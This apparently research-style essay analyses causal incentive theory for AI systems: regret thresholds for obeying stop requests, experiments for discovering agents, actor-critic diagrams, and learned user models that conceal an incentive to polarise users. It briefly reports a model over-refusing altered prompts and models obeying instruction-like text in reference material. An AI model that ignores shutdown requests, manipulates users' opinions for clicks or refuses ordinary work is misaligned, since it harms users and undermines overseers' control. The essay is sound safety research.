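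In that example the analyst would rather the system ignored the observation, but would want it to respond to a stop request. Everitt and colleagues mention the shutdown button as a variable on which designers may want a response incentive. Suppose a stop request arrives in 1% of episodes, and the system earns 1 if it stops when asked or continues when not asked, and 0 otherwise. The optimal policy obeys every request and earns 1. A system that cannot see the requests does best by always continuing, which earns 0.99. So the request is material, and every optimal policy responds to it, but the threshold is only 0.01.

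A score of 0.985, which is a regret of 0.015, doesn't show whether a trained policy obeys stop requests. The policy could ignore every request and also stop for no reason in 0.5% of episodes, or it could obey every request and stop for no reason in 1.5% of episodes.

A policy that scores above the threshold must obey some of the requests, but not necessarily all of them. If a policy obeys a share r of the requests, it earns at most 0.99 + 0.01·r, so a score of s implies that r is at least (s − 0.99) / 0.01.

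| Expected utility | Regret | Share of stop requests that the policy must obey |
|---|---|---|
| 0.985 | 0.015 | None |
| 0.990 | 0.010 | None |
| 0.993 | 0.007 | At least 30% |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | At least 90% |
| 0.9999 | 0.0001 | At least 99% |

The analyst can make the test more sensitive by making requests more frequent. If requests come in half of the test episodes, a policy that ignores them earns at most 0.5, and a score of 0.985 implies that the policy obeys at least 97% of them. More frequent requests also give a larger sample, since 500 ordinary episodes would contain only about five. The result applies to ordinary use only if requests look the same there and the policy treats the two settings alike.

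V\*<sub>−X</sub> is harder to estimate accurately. One can calculate it in the examples, but for a real task the obvious substitute is the score of a second system trained without the observation. That system is probably not optimal either, so its score is too low, and a trained policy might exceed the estimated threshold without using X. To rule this out, an analyst needs an upper bound on the score attainable without X, but a trained system's score is only a lower bound.

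The argument also extends beyond observations. For any behaviour that every optimal policy shows, the analyst can find the highest expected utility among policies that lack the behaviour, and any policy with higher expected utility must show it. In the original recommender, a policy that polarises at most a fifth of users has p no higher than 0.4 and expected utility of at most 0.52, so any policy with higher expected utility polarises more than a fifth. In the first of the grade models, a program that doesn't respond to race must ignore the school, so its accuracy is at most 60%. Any program with higher accuracy therefore responds to race and is counterfactually unfair.

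A policy can use an observation X without responding to interventions on it. If X has no effect on the system's other observations, an intervention on X changes only that one input. A policy whose decisions never changed under such interventions could do without X, so a policy that clears the threshold must respond to X. This argument fails if X affects another observation. Suppose a system receives an encrypted stop request along with the key. The key is material because the system can't read the request without it. But changing the key before the request is encrypted also changes the encrypted text, so the system still decodes the same request and makes the same decision. Carey's statement that a material observation *directly* influences the decision under every optimal policy is correct in this case, because "directly" means with the other observations held fixed.

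### Presence and strength

The diagram would be the same, and the stop request would be just as material, whether the request arrived in 50% of episodes or in one in a million. But the threshold would be 0.5 in the first case and 0.000001 in the second, and few trained systems would meet the second.

In a later post, Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that graphical analysis distinguishes only between an incentive to respond and none, and they suggest studying when an agent will respond *appropriately*. Carey finds in his thesis that the safety conditions for shutdown depend on exactly how one variable responds to another, not just on whether it does. He recommends that future work start from a safety problem and use incentive concepts where they come up, instead of developing the concepts first and then looking for applications.

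Measuring strength directly is difficult, as Carey also explains, because the definitions of response, control and impact incentives compare what happens in one case with what would have happened in the same case under a different intervention, and nobody can observe both. The threshold for an observation avoids this problem, since V\* and V\*<sub>−X</sub> are ordinary averages. The threshold is the amount of expected utility that a system must give up to avoid using the observation, which seems a reasonable measure of strength for someone with a trained system.

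### A route that is open but not used

An analyst can compute the inequality that defines an instrumental control incentive for a trained policy with any amount of regret, but the inequality can hold even if the policy never exerts that control. In the original recommender, it holds for the policy that never polarises anyone, which earns 0.50 but would earn 0.65 if opinions were polarised.

The inequality holds for all the other policies too. With the original click formula, the click rate changes by 0.15 × (1 − p) if we replace users' opinions with those the polarising post would produce, and by 0.15 × p if we replace them with those the neutral post would produce. At least one of these changes is above zero whatever p is. The inequality therefore shows that posts can affect clicks by changing opinions, but not whether the policy uses this route. Finding an incentive here doesn't distinguish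 the recommender that polarises half its users from the one that polarises nobody.

Intent comes closer, a concept Carey adapts from work by the computer scientist Joseph Halpern and the cognitive scientist Max Kleiman-Weiner. A policy counts as intending to influence X if a worse alternative would do at least as well if it had the same effect on X without any change in its actions. The never-polarising policy would do better than the optimal one if opinions were polarised anyway, so the optimal policy counts as intending to influence opinion. The never-polarising policy does not, because the test requires a worse alternative and the polarising policy does better.

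The test for intent also misses some cases. If the polarising post loses 0.2 in clicks instead of 0.1 and a learner settles on it by chance, it earns 0.45, less than the neutral post's 0.50. By this test the recommender then has no intent to polarise, although it polarises half its users. Applying the definition to a trained program also requires a model of the agent's beliefs, which the analyst has to supply somehow.

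### "The theory is about very capable systems"

Defenders of the method can reply that it was not meant for weak systems. In 2019 Everitt, Ortega and colleagues defended the assumption of perfect rationality as the limit that systems approach as they become more intelligent. The reward-tampering paper of the same year states that instrumental goals will matter mainly for systems capable enough to make use of them. On this view, the theory's predictions become more accurate as systems improve and their regret shrinks.

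This reply works well for positive verdicts with a sizeable threshold. A competent learner with enough data can easily meet the recommender's threshold of 0.05. The reply is weaker for rare events, because a system can improve in almost every way that its users notice and still ignore a request that matters in one episode in a hundred. It doesn't help with ties. Even an optimal program may use gender to choose between two equally good predictions, so however capable the program is, the lack of a response incentive doesn't guarantee that it won't respond to gender.

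Some experiments support the idea that stronger models respond less to irrelevant material. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applied 13 rule-based changes to the text of competition mathematics problems and found frontier models largely resilient, except Claude, which refused many of the altered prompts. Open-weight models lost up to 54% of their accuracy on average. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) introduced faults into written chains of reasoning and found that resistance to arithmetic errors rose from about 0.42 in the smallest models to between 0.80 and 0.90 in models with more than 500 billion parameters, while even small models ignored redundant steps.

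Other results go the opposite way. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) put text resembling instructions in reference material, where models should treat it as content. Larger models did better on standard benchmarks but were sometimes less robust to this text. Explicit reasoning made many models more distractible, and helped only in large models that activate just part of their network at a time. In the economics exam, reasoning raised overall accuracy but gave no protection against the irrelevant passage.

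This pattern fits the threshold calculation fairly well. More capable models have lower average regret on the tasks that training rewards. Reacting to formatting noise lowers scores on many of those tasks, so better models learn to ignore it. But training usually rewards following instructions, and a more capable model may have learned to do this more thoroughly, including when text only looks like an instruction. The defenders' reply therefore holds for some variables and fails for others, and an analyst who relies on it needs evidence about the variable in question, not about the system's general ability.

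The table below lists the verdicts with the policies that each one covers.

| Verdict | Policies it covers | What an analyst needs to apply it to a trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| The diagram admits no instrumental control incentive on X | Every policy | A correct diagram, and separate checks for side effects and for goals other than the utility |
| The diagram admits one, but the model lacks it | At least one optimal policy | The inequality, recomputed for the trained policy |
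| No path from X to the decision in the full diagram | Every policy | A complete list of inputs, including indirect effects of X |
| A path exists, but there is no response incentive on X | At least one optimal policy | A test that changes X and compares decisions |
| No impact incentive, because X is not downstream of the decision | Every policy | A correct diagram |
| No impact incentive, because no utility is downstream of the decision | At least one optimal policy | A measurement of the trained policy's impact |
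| The diagram admits an incentive | None | Numbers for the model, to establish whether it has the incentive |
| Observation X is material | Every policy that earns more than V\*<sub>−X</sub> | A score above an upper limit on V\*<sub>−X</sub> |
| Response incentive on X | All optimal policies, and any that earn more than the best policy that does not respond to X | A score above that level |
| Impact incentive on X | All optimal policies, and any that earn more than the best policy whose impact stays within the threshold c | A score above that level, and the same baseline |
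| Instrumental control incentive on X | All optimal policies, but only as regards the inequality | The inequality for the trained policy, and separate evidence that the policy uses the route |

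## Deciding by experiment what counts as the agent

Every conclusion about incentives depends on which variable the analyst labels as the decision and which as the utility. A wrong label can make the conclusion wrong even if the theorem behind it is correct, and the right labels are often unclear in a system with several trained parts. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton and colleagues propose finding the labels by experiment. The experimenter changes how a system's actions affect the world, lets the system adapt, and looks for the parts that behave differently afterwards.

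The method defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A firm that sets prices to maximise profit would choose other prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to them. A rock that happens to fit a pipe reduces the flow of water as well as any plug, but it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. An older formal definition was based on how far one can compress a description of a system's behaviour by supposing that the system pursues an objective. Kenton and colleagues object that this definition can count the rock as an agent, because it considers only what a system actually does. It also fails when a system makes a single yes-or-no choice, as the recommender with two posts does, because such behaviour is already too short to compress.

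The definition also helps to separate aims from accidents, because it counts a system as trying to influence a variable only if the system would adapt to changes in that influence. Suppose polarised users no longer clicked more than others. A training process that had settled on the polarising post because it got more clicks would drop it, while a program that showed the post by fixed default would not. The inequality behind the instrumental control incentive cannot make this distinction, since it holds even for a recommender that never uses its influence on opinion.

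### Interventions before and after the policy is set

An ordinary causal model of the recommender has three variables: the post D, the opinion O and the click rate U. Kenton and colleagues call these object-level variables and pair each with a mechanism variable, the rule that produces it from its causes. The mechanism of O is the share of users who are susceptible, the mechanism of U is the click formula, and the mechanism of D is the policy. Arrows can also connect mechanisms. An arrow from the susceptible share to the policy means that the recommender would end up with a different policy if that share were different. Arrows between mechanisms can form loops, unlike those between object-level variables. For example, two firms may each set prices in response to the other's pricing.

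An intervention on an object-level variable happens after the policy is set, so the agent cannot adapt to it. A mechanism intervention happens early enough for the agent or its training to adapt. Suppose the recommender's policy is to show everyone the polarising post, and then users stop being susceptible. If the change comes after training, the recommender keeps showing the polarising post and earns 0.40. If it comes before training, an optimal learner learns to show the neutral post and earns 0.50. An experimenter who made the change only after training would wrongly conclude that susceptibility does not affect the policy the system learns.

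In a repeated task, a mechanism intervention applies in every episode from the start of learning, and the experimenter measures the resulting policy over many episodes after learning has settled. An object-level intervention applies in one episode after that point. Kenton and colleagues show how the arrows between mechanisms arise in a bandit algorithm, which repeatedly picks one of several options and receives a reward. In their two-round diagram, the policy in round two depends on the choice and reward in round one, which in turn depend on the rule that generates rewards. Leaving out the round-one events and merging the two rounds gives a single arrow from the reward's mechanism to the policy.

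### The mouse and the cheese

In the main worked example, a mouse starts in the middle of a row of three squares and chooses to go left or right (D). The floor is icy, so it ends up (X) on the chosen side with probability p = 0.75 and on the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9. The utility U is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't.

If the mouse goes right, it gets the cheese by arriving there when the cheese is there (0.75 × 0.9) or by slipping left when the cheese is on the left (0.25 × 0.1), which adds up to 0.70. Two mechanism interventions reverse the best choice:

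| Chance of reaching the chosen side (p) | Chance that the cheese is on the right (q) | Cheese if the mouse goes right | Cheese if it goes left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |

Algorithm 1 first finds the arrows. For each pair of variables, including mechanisms, the experimenter holds all the others fixed, changes one of the pair and checks whether the distribution of the other changes. For the mouse, this yields the arrows from D to X and from X to U, and an arrow from each mechanism to its own variable. It also yields arrows from the slip probability and the location of the cheese to the policy, because the mouse changes its choice when either changes.

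The algorithm then marks some of the arrows between mechanisms as terminal. An arrow from the mechanism of W to the mechanism of V is terminal if it passes two tests:

- V's mechanism still responds to W's when W no longer affects anything downstream.
- V's mechanism stops responding to W's when V no longer affects anything downstream.

The first test shows whether W is itself a goal of the system or matters only for what it leads to. The second shows whether V changes for the sake of its effects. The experimenter must make these cuts as mechanism interventions too, so that the system can adapt to them.

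The arrow from the location of the cheese to the mouse's policy passes both tests. Getting the cheese affects nothing further in the model, so there is nothing to cut for the first test. In the second test, the experimenter tosses a coin to decide where the mouse lands. The mouse then gets the cheese half the time whatever it chooses and wherever the cheese is, so it has no reason to change its choice when the cheese moves. The arrow from the slip probability to the policy fails the first test. The mouse cares about its position only as a way to get cheese, so if it gets cheese at a fixed rate whichever square it lands on, it has no reason to care about slipping.

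Algorithm 2 uses the marks to label the variables. A variable is a decision if a terminal arrow enters its mechanism, and a utility if a terminal arrow leaves its mechanism. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal arrows belong to the same agent. The algorithm therefore labels the mouse's choice as a decision, the cheese as its utility and the position as an ordinary variable, which matches the diagram an analyst would have drawn by hand.

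A third algorithm works in reverse, deriving the arrows between mechanisms from a finished diagram, so an analyst can also use the method to check an existing diagram. For the recommender, the diagram implies that retraining after a change in the susceptible share or in the click formula can change the policy, and that only the arrow from the click formula is terminal. For the grade predictor, it implies that the policy responds to how schools affect education but not to how race affects school attendance, because the best prediction for each school depends only on how many of its students pass. If retraining gives a different pattern, either the diagram is wrong or training failed to find the best policy.

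### Thermostats and trained policies

A thermostat turns on the heater when the room is cold. If somebody altered the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still turn it on in the cold, so by this definition it isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently had they known that the heater would cool the room, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. By the same reasoning, Kenton and colleagues count the training process in reinforcement learning as an agent but not, in general, the frozen policy it produces.

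This can seem to count too many things as agents, since almost any designed object qualifies once its designer is included. Replying to comments on Kenton and colleagues' online summary of the paper, Everitt accepted that even a spinal reflex results from a kind of decision by evolution, because it would be different if humans had evolved in a different world. He distinguished this inherited agency from that of "proper agents", which, like humans but probably unlike ants, can adapt without being redesigned, retrained or re-evolved.

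Someone assessing a trained system therefore can't infer that it is an agent from a finding of agency in its training process. The frozen recommender with p = 0.2 isn't trying to polarise anyone in Kenton and colleagues' sense, but it polarises a tenth of its users.

Whether a frozen policy seems to adapt also depends on which observations the analyst includes. Consider a mouse that can see the cheese and always heads towards it. Moving the cheese from mostly right to mostly left makes the mouse go left more often, although its rule stays the same. An analyst who omitted what the mouse sees from the model would record a change in policy and classify the mouse as an agent. Altering the ice is a clearer test. If p fell to 0.25, this mouse would still head towards the cheese and would reach it only a quarter of the time, whereas a mouse that could adapt would learn to head the other way.

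### Models that adapt in context

Kenton and colleagues had in mind policies that stay fixed once training stops. But some current models change their behaviour while they run, without any change to their weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Researchers call this in-context reinforcement learning. *Reward Is Enough* (2025) describes it as a policy that depends on the present situation and on a context, a record of earlier events that grows as the model acts. It cites a 2023 experiment in which a model improved at new bandit problems where the best options were the opposite of those in its training problems, so the model could not have been relying on memorised answers.

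*Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought* (2026) notes that language models also show in-context reinforcement learning, since several rounds of prompting with numerical rewards can steadily improve their performance on control tasks. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026) limits the term to cases where the context carries evidence that can change later decisions in a task-relevant way, so a language model that only responds to a prompt or recalls a conversation doesn't qualify.

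For such models, the policy can change even when the weights are frozen. The derivation with two bandit rounds still works, because it requires only that the policy in a later round depend on what happened earlier, whether through the weights or through the context. A frozen model that adapts to changed rewards passes the test for an agent, and seems close to what Everitt meant by a proper agent. Kenton and colleagues' conclusion about trained policies, which they qualified with "in general", therefore needs checking for any model that receives feedback while it runs.

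The check needs no retraining. Suppose a language model runs the recommender and is given a log of earlier posts and clicks. The experimenter prepares two sets of logs with the same sequence of posts, half of them polarising. In one set the clicks come from a population where half the users are susceptible, and in the other from one where none are. If the model shows the polarising post less often after the second set, it's responding to the effects of posts.

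Keeping the sequence of posts the same matters because a model may copy the post it sees most often. Such a model would change its behaviour if the mix of posts in its log changed, but not if only the clicks did. *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026) argues that the simplest form of the technique, in which the context lists past attempts with their rewards, is closer to learning from examples than to reinforcement learning.

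The length of the log limits what any model can learn from it. With 20 records of each post, chance typically shifts the measured difference in click rate by about 0.16, three times the true difference of 0.05. A model that always chose the post with more clicks would choose the polarising one for about 62% of the first population's logs and 26% of the second's. An experimenter would need to compare many logs to see the change.

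Adaptation in context can also give one system two objectives. For example, developers may have trained the model on human ratings, while the log it adapts to in context records clicks as the reward. The training process and the running model then need separate diagrams with different utilities, and a conclusion about one is no evidence about the other.

### The actor and the critic

Kenton and colleagues use the method to re-examine several published diagrams, including one for a recommender trained on predicted clicks and one for agents whose actions a human can override. The method makes the largest difference for the actor-critic design, in which one part of a system chooses actions using another part's evaluations.

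In the single-step version, the critic produces a list Q of expected rewards, one for each possible action. The actor chooses an action A, which affects the state S, which determines the reward R. The actor's score is Y = Q(A), the critic's expected reward for the action taken. The critic's score is W = −(R − Y)², which is highest when the expected reward equals the actual reward.

In 2019 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano questioned the reliability of incentive analysis because an analyst could reasonably draw this system with the critic as its only decision-maker. In that diagram no path runs from the critic's list to the state or the reward, so there is no instrumental control incentive on either. The analyst would conclude that the system isn't trying to influence them, although in any ordinary sense it is. A missing path is normally the most secure basis for a conclusion, because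 the theorem then holds for every policy, good or bad. The mistake here is in the diagram, so measuring the system's regret would not reveal it.

Experiments would expose it. In a recommender of this design, A is the post, S is the user's opinion and R is the click rate, which also depends directly on the post. Suppose the critic expects 0.50 for the neutral post and 0.55 for the polarising one, so the actor shows the polarising post. The experimenter then makes all users unsusceptible and retrains different parts of the system:

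| What adapts after the change | Critic's expected clicks for the polarising post | Actor's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.55 | Polarising |
| The actor | 0.55 | Polarising |
| The critic | 0.40 | Polarising |
| Both | 0.40 | Neutral |

The critic responds directly to the change in users, while the actor follows the critic's numbers, so the change reaches the actor's policy only through the critic. The terminal arrows run from the mechanism of Y to the actor's policy and from the mechanism of W to the critic's policy. Algorithm 2 therefore finds two agents with different utilities, where the faulty diagram had one.

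The corrected diagram doesn't settle the original question, because instrumental control incentives are defined only for a single agent. Kenton and colleagues say that a definition for several agents would have to capture the joint influence of the actor and critic, and they leave it for others to develop. Meanwhile, an analyst can draw a coarser diagram that treats the whole system as one agent, and this diagram admits instrumental control incentives on the state and the reward. Both diagrams describe the system accurately at different levels of detail. The coarser one is better for questions about what the whole system will do, and the matching experiment lets every trained part adapt at once.

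Even then, the best policy for each part may not add up to the best policy for the system. Suppose the critic estimates 0.50 for the neutral post and, wrongly, 0.45 for the polarising one. The actor's best policy is then to show only the neutral post. The critic's estimate for that post is right, and its error about the other post doesn't lower its score because nobody sees that post. Neither part can improve its score by changing alone, yet the system earns 0.50 when it could earn 0.55. Making all users unsusceptible would leave the actor's choice unchanged, so an experimenter could conclude that the system has no incentive to influence opinions.

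### Where the optimum returns

Kenton and colleagues prove that Algorithms 1 and 2 together recover the true diagram, provided that five assumptions hold:

1. Each connected group of decisions and utilities belongs to a single agent and contains at least one of each.
2. Under any set of mechanism interventions, every agent plays a best response, meaning that it maximises its expected utility given what the others do, in every situation where it has to decide.
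3. When several policies are equally good, an agent always picks the same one.
4. Only decisions have mechanisms that receive terminal arrows.
5. The experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes in any way.

The second assumption is stronger than assuming that the deployed policy is optimal, because training has to find the optimum both in the modelled world and in every altered world that the experimenter creates.

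An experiment can miss an arrow if the learner doesn't always switch to the optimal policy. In the recommender example, if a share s of users are susceptible, the polarising post earns 0.4 + 0.3·s and the neutral post earns 0.50, so the polarising post is better only if s is above one third. Lowering s from 0.5 to 0.3 therefore changes the optimal policy, but the neutral post is then better by only 0.01, or one click in a hundred. A learner that keeps its old policy unless another is better by at least 0.02 would go on showing the polarising post. The experimenter would see no response and leave out the arrow from the susceptible share to the policy. If the experimenter lowered s to 0 instead, the neutral post would be better by 0.10, the learner would switch, and the experimenter would include the arrow.

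The next table adds the noisy learner that tries each post on 200 users and keeps whichever drew more clicks.

| Susceptible share | Polarising post earns | Optimal post | Gap | Post chosen by the learner that ignores gaps under 0.02 | Runs in which the noisy learner picks the polarising post |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.55 | Polarising | 0.05 | Polarising | 84% |
| 0.3 | 0.49 | Neutral | 0.01 | Polarising | 42% |
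| 0 | 0.40 | Neutral | 0.10 | Neutral | 2% |

A large intervention isn't necessarily informative. Lowering s from 0.9 to 0.4 is a bigger change than lowering it from 0.5 to 0.3, but the polarising post is still the better one at 0.4, so even a perfect learner would keep it. A learner that reliably keeps the better post will switch only if the change makes the other post better by a margin it can detect.

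The noisy learner can also appear to respond to a change when it hasn't. Two training runs in the same unaltered world end with different posts more than a quarter of the time, so an experimenter who trained once before a change and once after it could easily mistake chance for adaptation. Noise can also hide a decision. The second test for a terminal arrow requires that the policy stop responding once posts have no effect. In that world the noisy learner picks each post about half the time, so two runs differ about half the time. An experimenter who read the difference as a response would remove the terminal mark, and the algorithm would then find no decision. Comparing the share of runs that end with each post avoids both errors but takes many runs. About 20 per setting would usually be enough to tell 84% from 42%.

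The proof that the method finds real decisions depends much less on optimality than the assumption suggests. In the proof, the experimenter sets the agent's utility to 1 for one choice and 0 for the other, then swaps the two. For the recommender, one post would always get a click and the other never would. Almost any learner would notice the swap, so a system that does not adapt to it is very probably not an agent in this sense. A system that does not adapt to a small change may only be an imprecise learner, so experimenters should start with the most extreme interventions available.

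Extreme interventions require the fifth assumption, which is realistic in a simulator but almost never outside one. A company can't make its real users immune to polarising posts, and it shouldn't make them more susceptible for the sake of an experiment. Suppose the most it can do is lower the susceptible share from 0.5 to 0.4, for instance with a media literacy campaign. The polarising post still earns more, 0.52 against 0.50, so a learner that reliably finds the higher-earning post won't change its choice. The noisy learner would pick the polarising post in about 66% of runs instead of 84%, but 20 runs per setting would often fail to show that difference.

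Measuring how much an agent adapts, rather than whether it adapts, avoids some of the difficulty. MacDermott and colleagues suggest comparing an agent's performance with and without an intervention, for example by its worst-case regret, the largest regret under any of the interventions tried. They separate changes to the environment, which show how robust the agent is, from changes to the utility, which show how easily someone can redirect it to a new goal. The learner that ignores gaps under 0.02 has a regret below 0.02 whatever the susceptible share, so it adapts almost perfectly by this measure, although a yes-or-no test with s = 0.3 would have shown no adaptation.

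### A weaker assumption about rationality

Causal games extend causal influence diagrams to several decision-makers and explicitly represent the assumption about how agents choose. Each decision has a rationality relation, which lists the policies the agent might adopt for each combination of the other mechanisms. Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024) describe these relations in *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, taking them from earlier work by Lewis Hammond and colleagues. Each list contains one or more policies, usually the agent's best responses, though the formalism doesn't require them to be.

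An analyst could instead list every policy with regret of at most 0.02. If half of users are susceptible (s = 0.5), a recommender that shows the polarising post with probability p has regret 0.05 × (1 − p), so the relation allows any p of at least 0.6. With s = 0.3, regret is 0.01 × p, and the relation allows every policy. With s = 0, regret is 0.10 × p, and the relation allows any p up to 0.2.

The range for s = 0.5 overlaps with the range for s = 0.3, so a recommender could keep p = 0.8 in both worlds, and the experiment might show no response. It doesn't overlap with the range for s = 0, so any recommender that meets the limit must change its policy. An experimenter can therefore calculate in advance which interventions are certain to produce a response. Lowering the share from 0.5 to anything below about 0.22 is enough.

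So the relation can express a weaker assumption, but it doesn't prove the theorem under that assumption. Mishra and colleagues mostly assume best responses, and so does the proof that the discovery algorithms are correct. If the assumption were a limit on regret instead, that proof would have to change, and a missing arrow would mean only that the system did not respond to the changes tried. The analyst would also need evidence that training keeps regret under the limit in the altered worlds, where the system may not have been tested.

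Earlier work also assumed that either every agent can adapt to an intervention or none can. Mishra and colleagues' framework allows some agents to adapt and others not, as when a developer retrains a critic but leaves the actor unchanged.

### What the test demands in practice

The labels the method assigns depend on which variables the analyst includes. If the model of the recommender omits clicks, then opinion has no effects within the model, the policy still responds to the susceptible share, and the algorithms label opinion as the utility. The recommender then appears to aim at polarising users for its own sake. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and illustrate it with a thermometer. In a model that includes the blueprint, the finished thermometer and the accuracy of its readings, accuracy is the utility. In a model with only the blueprint and the thermometer, the thermometer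 is the utility. Neither model is wrong, but an analyst who wants to identify a system's ultimate goal has to include the variables furthest downstream.

Kenton and colleagues advise choosing variables, including mechanisms, that the experimenter can clearly measure and change, and whose values cover every possibility without overlapping. No variable's value should rule out a value of another by definition. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) also object that somebody has to decide by hand which variables are mechanisms, and that the verdict is only yes or no. Commenting on the paper's online summary, Carey doubted that there is a right way to choose the mechanisms in physical systems. For example, one would have to decide whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy and how accurate an ant's beliefs about a coming battle must be. He thought the definition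 did more to show how hard it is to identify agents than how to do it. Everitt replied that the derivation from repeated rounds gives a natural way to divide the variables. That answer suits a recommender, which repeats the same task millions of times, better than a system that performs a task only once.

Then there is the cost of training. For the recommender, the smallest useful set of experiments has seven settings:

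- one run of the original system, one with a changed susceptible share and one with a changed click formula;
- two with different susceptible shares while clicks stay at a fixed rate, to test whether the arrow from opinion is terminal;
- two with different fixed click rates while posts affect neither opinions nor clicks, to test whether the arrow from clicks is terminal.

With 20 training runs per setting and 400 users per run, a system with two posts and three variables requires 56,000 users. In the discussion of the paper, Kenton estimated that the work grows with the square of the number of variables, but said he hadn't considered the question in detail. The number of pairs does grow that way, but to rule out an arrow between two variables, the algorithm as written requires testing every combination of values of all the others. With ten two-valued variables, that means 256 combinations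 for a single pair. Kenton suggests merging variables when there is too much work, and expects that this will usually preserve whether the system contains any agents, though not how many.

The count of agents can also be wrong when agents share a utility. Kenton and colleagues consider an assistance game, in which a robot tries to help a human whose preferences it cannot see directly, and both receive the same utility. Algorithm 2 treats the human and the robot as a single agent because the terminal arrows connect all of their decisions to that one utility. It would also merge a commercial recommender's click predictor and ranker if both were trained directly on clicks. Merging those two modules does little harm, but a safety analysis of the assistance game has to distinguish the human, who knows the preferences, from the robot, which has to infer them.

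The algorithms also fail when an agent's choice affects its own utility only by changing how another agent behaves. In Kenton and colleagues' example, the first agent's choice directly affects only the second agent's utility, while the second agent's choice affects both utilities. The first agent can still gain by choosing a policy that the second will respond to, but the best-response assumption excludes such strategies. The algorithms label the second agent's decision and utility correctly but mislabel the first agent's as ordinary variables.

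Few developers of large models could afford dozens of training runs to check a diagram. Kenton and colleagues say that analysts can also run the experiments as thought experiments, and in the discussion Everitt described the paper's main value as conceptual clarification, with the practicality of the algorithms "almost irrelevant". A thought experiment would have been enough to catch the faulty actor-critic diagram. But in a thought experiment the analyst has to supply the system's response, and naturally does so by working out the best response in the altered world. Labels produced this way assume an optimal policy just as much as the incentive analysis that uses them.

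## Checking whether the objective depends on what the system can influence

An analyst can label the decision and the utility correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion, because an objective learned from data may already contain the influence that its designers meant to exclude. In the standard example, Everitt and colleagues proposed in 2021 to fix the recommender by rewarding it for the clicks predicted by a separately trained user model instead of the user's real clicks. In the new diagram, the reward depends on the post and on a model of the user's original opinions. The post still changes later opinions, but no arrow runs from those opinions to the reward, so the diagram admits no instrumental control incentive on opinion.

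They warned that the proposal's prediction has to be about the original user and must leave out the effect of opinions that earlier posts have changed. They thought one way to achieve this was to train the model on posts offered one at a time.

### A user model fitted to past clicks

Kenton and colleagues asked in 2022 where the user model comes from. Companies commonly fit one to past clicks by people who had already reacted to the posts they saw. If they had reacted differently, the model would predict different clicks, and training would produce a different policy. So there is an arrow from the mechanism of opinion to the mechanism of the reward, and another from there to the policy. An ordinary causal influence diagram leaves out these arrows.

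Suppose a company shows each of the two posts to many users and uses each post's average click rate as its prediction. The predictions then match the real click rates, so a recommender trained on them makes the same choice as one trained on real clicks, whatever the share of susceptible users. The redesign has removed the path from the diagram without changing the behaviour. With half of users susceptible, the reward is now 0.50 + 0.05·D. Opinion doesn't appear in this formula, but the 0.05 exists only because the post polarises people. The theorem about the diagram is still true, but "no instrumental control incentive" doesn't imply "the system isn't trying to influence opinion", since this system adapts to changes in its influence.

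Offering posts one at a time solves part of the problem. Koen Holtman gives an example in a comment on Armstrong and Gorman's *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021), a critique of the proposal. A recommender lines up five posts, and the user leaves at the first one they don't click. Users click a cat post half the time. They click a first panda post only 40% of the time, but anyone who clicks it becomes a panda enthusiast and clicks every later one. Five cat posts get 0.97 clicks on average, and five panda posts get 2. A model fitted to logs of such sequences would estimate a click rate of 77% for the panda posts users are offered and 50% for cat posts. A model fitted to single posts would estimate 40% for panda posts, so the recommender would choose cats.

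In the two-post example the remedy fails, because the post changes the user's opinion before the user clicks. Even if every user sees only one post, the log shows 0.55 for the polarising one. Ward, Everitt and colleagues make the same point about "likes" in *Reward hacking from a causal perspective*. People usually read a post before deciding whether to like it, so the incentive to influence their emotions exists even in a single interaction.

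If the company refits the model each month on clicks from its own recommendations, this month's posts change users' opinions, which change their clicks and so next month's rewards. If the recommender is trained to maximise reward over several months, its posts then affect its reward through opinion. A diagram of a single month omits this causal path.

### How to check a training pipeline

Kenton and colleagues conclude that graphical incentive analysis is trustworthy only when no mechanism other than a decision's has an incoming arrow from another mechanism. Their discovery experiments don't enforce this condition. Algorithm 1 would find the arrow into the reward's mechanism, but the arrow isn't terminal, because the predictions follow the logs whether or not anything depends on the predictions. Algorithm 2 therefore drops the arrow and returns the reassuring diagram.

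They consider the condition reasonable in many settings because causal modelling usually assumes independent mechanisms. For instance, altitude affects air temperature in the same way in every country, however the country's mountains are distributed. A reward learned from people's reactions is different, and an analyst should check it as follows.

1. List every part of the objective that came from data, such as a user model, a reward model trained on ratings, or a weight that somebody tuned to past results.
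2. For each part, find out whether the people in the data had already been exposed to the system's outputs, or to a predecessor's, when they responded.
3. Change how people react, collect the data again and refit that part alone, with everything else fixed. An arrow exists if the refitted part differs.
4. Compare the predictions of the refitted part, and not just the policy trained on it.

The fourth step matters because a policy can stay the same after a small change, as in the discovery experiments. Lowering the susceptible share from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the prediction for the polarising post only from 0.55 to 0.52, so that post remains optimal. Testing the user model also avoids assuming that training finds the optimum, and it takes little compute. With 200 simulated users in each of two populations, one with half its users susceptible and the other with none, the predictions for the polarising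 post would differ by about 0.15, three times the typical chance variation.

With real users, a company that surveys opinions could instead fit the model separately to users whose opinions moved after the polarising post and to users whose opinions did not. In the example, the two fits give 0.70 and 0.40. A gap like this in real data would be suggestive but not conclusive, because the two groups may differ in other ways.

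If the check finds an arrow, the analyst can't rely on the path being absent. The arrow doesn't prove that the system will manipulate anyone, since at a susceptible share of 0.3 the optimal post is neutral. The same check applies to MONA, the training method of Farquhar and colleagues, in which an overseer's approval replaces later rewards. If the overseer had learned what to approve from records of which actions led to high rewards later, the approval would depend on how later states respond to actions.

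### Leaving the influence out on purpose

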